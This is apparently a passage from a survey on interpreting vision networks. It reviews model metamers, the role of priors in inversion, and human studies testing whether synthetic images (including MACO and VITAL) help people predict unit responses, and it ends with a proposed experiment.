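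Kamao and colleagues look for a different mismatch from Feather and colleagues, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Feather and colleagues, who found the best recognition at early stages and the worst at late ones, used metamers, which reveal changes that people notice but the network does not respond to. An early layer responds to a great deal of fine detail, so it misses few such changes and people can recognise its metamers. Kamao and colleagues look for changes that the network responds to but people overlook, and an early layer's sensitivity to detail means that it responds to many of those.

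The viewing conditions may also have contributed to the result. The images appeared 4 to 12 degrees away from where participants were looking, where people see fine detail poorly, and the thresholds for the early layer were higher at 8 and 12 degrees than at 4. The study tested whether people could tell two images apart, so it doesn't show how recognisable an inversion would be. Its procedure could be adapted to measure this by holding a layer's code fixed, changing the image step by step, and using people's answers to find the point at which they no longer see the object.

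### What does passing or failing the test mean?

Passing the recognition test shows little by itself. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copies its input would pass, because its only metamer is the original photograph. Early layers pass for nearly the same reason. A pass is more informative when a metamer from a late layer looks different from the photograph but still shows a recognisable dog, because the network has then discarded information that people don't need to recognise the dog. To separate these two kinds of pass, Feather and colleagues suggest also testing whether people can tell the metamer from the photograph.

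People's failure to recognise metamers is more informative, but the search may favour some metamers over others. The basic finding holds regardless, because a layer that gives a photograph of a dog and a patch of static the same code differs from human vision, however rare such static may be. Uneven sampling matters more for comparisons between networks. Suppose that half of each network's metamers are recognisable, but the search finds the recognisable half more easily in one network. That network would wrongly appear more human-like. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to expect such a bias but can't exclude it.

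Nanda and colleagues weaken the suggestion that similar codes require similar content in a robust network. They added a term to the search that increases the image's LPIPS distance from the photograph while the code stays close to the target. With this term, even adversarially trained networks gave images that looked nothing like the photograph, and almost no inversion from any network was closer to the photograph than to the noise. So robust networks also treat very different images as equivalent, but an ordinary search from noise doesn't usually end at those images.

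### Does a prior hide the mismatch?

Feather and colleagues object that priors make visualisations look more natural but "mask the extent to which they otherwise diverge" from anything meaningful to a viewer. They left priors out of their main experiments because priors would defeat the purpose of the test. The toy network shows this masking effect. With a penalty on the fine pattern, all three versions produce the same clean fox. Without it, the first version gives a nearly blank image with a faint pattern, which shows how little an image has to look like a fox for that version to treat it as one.

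Mahendran and Vedaldi used a prior to exclude such unnatural images from the search because they wanted to know which natural-looking images share a code, and so what a layer keeps from photographs. If fc7 gives a patch of static the same code as a photograph of a spoonbill, we learn that fc7 is a poor model of human vision, but not whether it records the position of the bird's legs. Feather and colleagues instead ask whether people and the network ignore the same changes. Images made with a prior can't be used to test this, because the prior has already removed many of the images on which people and the network would disagree.

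The objection is therefore right about one use of priors, judging whether a layer represents a scene roughly as people do. A clear inversion of a deep layer may convince people that it does, but the metamers show that this would often be wrong. Nanda and colleagues argue that this is why studies that used priors found human-like late layers and studies without priors found the opposite. They recommend not using a prior when comparing networks.

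Leaving out the prior is sensible for comparisons, but it doesn't make the search neutral. The search still starts from noise and stops at the first good match, which favours images that look like noise. In the toy network with w = 20, the clean fox is just as good a match as the faint pattern, but the search finds the pattern because it is closer to the starting point.

A better procedure would invert each code three times, with a prior, without one, and with Nanda and colleagues' term that pushes the image away from the photograph. Different people would name the objects in each version, and the researchers would report how closely each image matched the code. If people recognised the object only with the prior, recognition would depend on the prior. If they recognised it in the first two versions but not the third, the layer would keep enough information for ordinary inversion to recover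 the object, but not enough to rule out images that look nothing like it.

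## Do synthetic images help people predict what a network responds to?

If people understand what a part of a network responds to, they should be able to predict its response to an image they haven't seen before. Researchers have tested such predictions for activation maximisation, which, unlike inversion, has no code to match. These tests matter for inversion because they measure understanding by whether people's predictions are correct. The studies of inversion had people name objects, match pictures or choose the clearer picture, tasks a person could do well without being able to predict anything about the network.

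*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, gives a simple formula for this kind of understanding:

$$\text{utility}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

If people predict a network's responses correctly 70% of the time with synthetic images and 60% of the time without them, the images raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. People may reach 60% through sensible guesses about the photographs, so a study that doesn't measure accuracy without the synthetic images can make useless ones look helpful.

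### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the synthetic images of Olah and colleagues on Inception V1. Each image maximised or minimised one channel's activation, averaged over all its positions. Later studies call such a channel a unit.

In a typical trial, the participant sees nine reference images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it very little. The references are either all synthetic or all photographs. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, appear between the two sets. The participant picks the one they think excites the unit more, says how confident they are, and then learns the right answer.

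The first experiment tested 10 people who knew about convolutional networks, on 45 units. The second tested 23 people, 13 of whom lacked that background, on 80 units, and also varied the number of references. The margins are two standard errors.

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
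| Second experiment, one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

(The results section of the paper gives 64% rather than 65% for the single synthetic image.)

Without references, people in the first experiment were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the synthetic images clearly helped. If people know the answer in a fraction k of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. On this rough assumption, people in the first experiment knew the answer in 64% of trials with the full set of synthetic images, but in only 30% with a single one, which is what publications often show for each unit.

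The score for synthetic images also fell by 10 points between the two experiments, while the score for photographs barely changed. The two experiments used different participants and different units. Expertise probably doesn't explain the drop, because experts and lay people did about equally well in the second experiment. The 82% score may therefore depend on which units the researchers tested.

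People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. But their opinions of the synthetic images were a poor guide to the images' usefulness. When Borowski and colleagues asked how intuitive the images seemed, the ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral, although the same people answered correctly 82% of the time using such images. Mahendran and Vedaldi relied on stated preferences, and this result is another reason not to.

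### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

A participant can pick the right photograph without knowing what in it activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, so a participant who wrongly believes it responds to dogs' legs will usually still choose the photograph with a dog. Supporters of synthetic images have argued that the images avoid this problem by showing only the features that cause the response.

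Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took two copies of the same photograph and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel square. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought excited the unit more. To choose correctly, they had to know which part of the photograph mattered for the unit's activation.

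The project involved 323 crowd workers. The main comparison had five groups of 50, and each worker answered one trial for each of 18 units in Inception V1. One group saw synthetic images as references, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, one saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and one saw no references.

| References or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No references | 60 ± 3% |
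| Synthetic images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixed or blurred | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |
| Always keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Always cover the area with less contrast | 63% |

The abstract gives 68% for synthetic images. By either figure, synthetic images improved predictions by only 7 or 8 points, and the other kinds of references helped about as much. The last two rows are baselines that use no references. Someone who assumed that the main object mattered would have scored within a few points of the people who saw synthetic images.

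The task may have been too hard to reveal larger differences. The paper's two first authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, so some trials may have been difficult because the effects were too similar. A few units were easy, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for most units people scored close to or just above chance. The results therefore do not support the claim that synthetic images isolate the cause of a response, though the images might have shown some advantage if the covered copies had differed more clearly.

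### Did photographs have an unfair advantage?

The test images in the first task were photographs, which may have favoured photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies. First, researchers mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images, so those are the right images for the test. Second, supporters of synthetic images claim that these images can show a unit's preferences more precisely because they are free from the limits of photographs. If so, they should also help people predict the unit's response to photographs.

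These replies justify the choice of test but don't explain why photographs did better. Photographs may contain more information about the unit, or people may find it easier to match one photograph with another. If all nine references show cows in a field, a participant can choose the new photograph of a cow in a field without knowing what the unit detects.

The task with covered photographs provides some evidence for the second explanation. Both choices in that task are copies of the same photograph, so general resemblance to the references is much less useful. The advantage of photographs disappeared, but all scores were low, which may have hidden a real difference. Synthetic images may also be less informative because, as Geirhos and colleagues found, they can excite a unit through unusual activity in earlier layers.

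Photographs that break the usual associations could test the objection more directly. For a unit that responds to grass, participants could choose between a cow on sand and an empty lawn. If photographs of cows on grass led them to choose the cow, but synthetic images of grass led them to choose the lawn, the synthetic images would have the precision their supporters claim. If photographs still did better, resemblance would be a less likely explanation for their advantage.

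### Are larger or newer networks easier to predict?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs on nine networks. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

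There were reasons to expect larger networks to be easier to interpret. A network with more units can use a separate unit for each feature, instead of having one unit respond to several unrelated features. Networks trained on more images also tend to make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on more familiar features.

Neither larger networks nor more training data made the units easier to predict. With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the most modern designs in the study, than on Inception V1, which was almost a decade old.

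Zimmermann and colleagues found that photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network on which they compared the two. They did not make synthetic images for the vision transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted method. Synthetic images were significantly more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard one, but photographs were still far more useful. Adversarial training similarly made model metamers easier to recognise.

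Comparing networks using synthetic images is less reliable than comparing them using photographs, because only the synthetic images depend on the method of Olah and colleagues, which researchers had developed mainly on Inception V1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted how long the search ran and how strongly it favoured varied images, so that the images would excite each network's units to a comparable degree, but they could not revisit every design choice. People may therefore have done worse on a network because the method suited it badly.

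The 80% accuracy also comes from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder. This fits the mathematical argument by Geirhos and colleagues that you can infer little about a function's values in between from its maximum and minimum.

### MACO: fixing the frequency spectrum

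One response to these disappointing results is to make better synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, a method that restricts an image's frequency spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves, or striped patterns, of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase, which sets their position.

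Olah and colleagues' method searches over both magnitude and phase, and favours broad stripes. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer, the images still contained much more fine striping than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases. They chose this constraint because people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects.

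For example, suppose a row of four pixels is the sum of a broad wave, (10, 0, −10, 0), and a fine one, (1, −1, 1, −1), which gives (11, −1, −9, −1). MACO can shift the broad wave by one pixel, which changes the row to (1, 9, 1, −11). It can't increase the fine wave's amplitude from 1 to 10, however strongly the unit responds to that wave. A search with a smoothness penalty could do so whenever the gain in activation outweighed the penalty.

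The search also adds noise and crops the image at random. When Fel and colleagues removed both steps, the score for the target class more than doubled, from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less natural as measured by FID, which worsened from 208 to 325. The two steps therefore made the images more natural but reduced the unit's response, much as a stronger prior in inversion often gives a poorer match.

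Fel and colleagues also used MACO for inversion. Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, the inversion must contain waves as strong as those of an average photograph. A photograph of a clear sky has much weaker fine waves, so MACO cannot return it, even though the photograph matches its own code perfectly. Texture in such an inversion is therefore not evidence that the code records texture.

To test whether MACO helps people, Fel and colleagues adapted the covered-photograph task. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each participant saw either no visualisations, images made with Olah and colleagues' method, or MACO images with or without a mask that hid unimportant areas. The 57 trials covered 19 ImageNet classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer.

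In a pilot study with 42 people, participants who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto a different object or another part of the same object.

The main results are differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a log-odds increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

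| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against Olah and colleagues' method | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| MACO without mask, against Olah and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 1.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant. For example, if people without images were right 60% of the time, people shown MACO images would be right about 75% of the time with the mask and 79% without it, and people shown images from the older method about 66%. The older method was not significantly better than no images, and the two versions of MACO did not differ significantly.

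This is good evidence that the choice of method matters, but it leaves open whether MACO shows people anything beyond the name of the class. All the units were in the output layer, so each represented a class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. Someone who recognised a peacock in the MACO image could answer correctly by choosing the copy in which more of the peacock was visible. The study had no group that saw only the word "peacock", and such a group might have done as well. It also didn't include photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

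People did worse on the vision transformer than on the other two networks. Fel and colleagues conclude that the transformer was harder to interpret, but the covered photographs may have been harder to judge. The statistical model they chose assumes that the network had the same effect in every group, including the group without visualisations, which had nothing to interpret.

### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

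VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, constrains the image by matching its sorted activations in each channel to the average sorted activations of a set of photographs. The set is 50 random photographs of the class for an output unit, or the patches of training photographs that most excite the unit for an inner one. Small penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values remove leftover noise.

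The choice of photographs matters a great deal. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class, the share of images that CLIP classified correctly fell from 67% to 47%, while ResNet50, the network under study, still classified 99.9% of them correctly. Badly chosen photographs can therefore add misleading material to an image without changing how the network classifies it.

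When 58 people rated and described visualisations, VITAL's clearest advantage was in the descriptions. The median similarity score between a description and the hidden class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. At the 5th percentile, the score was about 0.5 for VITAL, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a choice task modelled on the studies by Zimmermann and colleagues and Fel and colleagues. The task had 42 participants and used four output units and nine inner units of ResNet50.

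| Method | Correct, output units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion is an older method that also uses statistics of the network's activations, but it makes images only for classes.

VITAL did best or joint best, but the differences amount to very few answers. Judging from the percentages and the design, each method probably received 42 answers for output units and 126 for inner units. If so, VITAL had 42 correct answers to MACO's 39 for output units, and 120 to 112 for inner units. The second difference falls just short of significance in an ordinary test, even if one treats all the answers as independent.

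The results also don't include a group without visualisations or one shown photographs instead. In the MACO pilot, people scored 83% without any images to help them. If these trials were equally easy, most of the correct answers would have come from guesses about the test photographs, and VITAL's utility on inner units would be about 12 points. If people would score only 50% without such images, it would be about 45 points.

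### Can a computer estimate how well people would do?

Experiments with thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every unit in a large network. Zimmermann and colleagues released the 130,000 answers they collected, partly so that researchers could develop automatic scores and check them against human judgements.

One way to score a unit is to replace the participant with a program that uses a measure of visual similarity. For each of the two new photographs, the program computes the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. If these averages are 0.7 and 0.4 for the first photograph, and 0.5 and 0.6 for the second, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the program chooses the first. The unit's score is the share of correct choices over many such pairs.

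Even a perfect automatic score would not agree perfectly with the human data, because chance affects people's answers. In the 2023 study, 30 people judged each unit. If their true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points. If the units' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between a perfect score and the measured accuracies is only about 0.8. An automatic score with a correlation of 0.7 would be close to that limit, although 0.7 might look mediocre on its own.

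Such a score would also have the same weakness as the task. A program that compares whole photographs would succeed whenever the strong references and the right answer all show cows in a field. This could become a serious problem if researchers trained networks to improve the score, which Zimmermann and colleagues suggest as a long-term use. A network might learn units that respond most strongly to photographs that look alike, without making it any easier for people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response.

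Other automatic measures score the synthetic images. For ResNet50, CLIP recognised the right class in 67% of VITAL's images, 30% of DeepInversion's, 13% of MACO's and 7% of those made with Olah and colleagues' method. People's results for output units in the choice task followed the same order, except that they did equally well with VITAL and DeepInversion. But the gap between VITAL and MACO was 54 points for CLIP and only 7 for people. CLIP had to pick the exact class out of 1,000, whereas people had to choose between two photographs, and a rough impression of the class may be enough for that.

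These measures also vary a lot between studies. Fel and colleagues report that six other networks correctly classified 82–97% of the MACO images made for a ResNet. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 correctly classified only 29% of the MACO images made for it. The studies used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, so these figures don't contradict each other, but an automatic score clearly depends on the settings as well as the method.

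For inner units, Görgün and colleagues measured how often a synthetic image excited the unit more strongly than a photograph from the 50 that excited it most. Across 90 units, this happened about 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for Olah and colleagues' method and 26% for MACO. VITAL's images were strong examples of what excites these units, while images from the other two methods usually excited them less than the top photographs did. The measure does not show whether people can tell which part of the image causes the response.

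Fel and colleagues acknowledge that none of their automatic measures is sufficient on its own and that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. A unit may respond to something that rarely occurs in photographs, and an image of it would score badly on realism.

### A proposal for testing inversions by prediction

The same kind of task could test whether pre-images show people what a layer's code leaves out. In the proposed design, participants would see a reference photograph and several pre-images of its code, then predict which of two altered versions of the photograph has a code closer to the original's.

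The alterations could include moving an object, changing its colour, mirroring the photograph or replacing the background. For each altered photograph, the researchers would compute the reconstruction error with Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 formula, as if it were a pre-image. Each trial would pair an alteration that barely changes the code with one that changes it a lot. The two alterations should be about equally visible, because otherwise participants could do well by always choosing the less visible one.

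The two-pixel network that adds up its inputs shows what people could learn from synthetic images. The reference image is (2, 0), with the code 2, and two searches without a prior returned (1.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.8). One alteration swaps the pixels, giving (0, 2), and the other brightens the left pixel slightly, giving (2.5, 0). The swap is much more visible but leaves the code at 2, so its error is 0. The brightening changes the code to 2.5, an error of about 0.06. Someone who has noticed from the search results that brightness can move between the pixels without changing the code should choose the swap. With a strong smoothness prior, every search returns something close to (1, 1), so the participant has less variety to learn from.

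For pre-images of a photograph's code, the task could test whether the differences between them, such as the position of the spoonbill's legs, are real invariances. A participant who relies on the pre-images will predict that moving the legs in the photograph hardly changes the code. If the code changes a lot, the participant was wrong to rely on them, however clear they looked.

The study would need at least these groups:

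- people who see only the reference photograph;
- people who see pre-images made without a prior, with a smoothness prior or with a learned prior;
- people who see other photographs whose codes are closest to the target;
- people who see pre-images of the same photograph from a different layer.

The first group measures how well people can guess from the photograph alone, and subtracting its score from that of the group shown pre-images gives the utility of the pre-images. The group shown other photographs provides a comparison with natural images, which synthetic images failed to beat in activation maximisation. This comparison is demanding only if the collection contains photographs with codes close to the original's, so the researchers should report those distances along with the errors of the pre-images. The last group controls for people's general ideas about what networks ignore.

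The researchers would need roughly 560 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 68%, which is about the size of the effect in the 2021 study.

A layer's invariances can differ between photographs, so some trials should apply the alterations to a second photograph, such as another spoonbill, whose pre-images the participant hasn't seen. If participants predict well only for the first photograph, they have learned about that photograph's code from its pre-images, but not about the layer in general.
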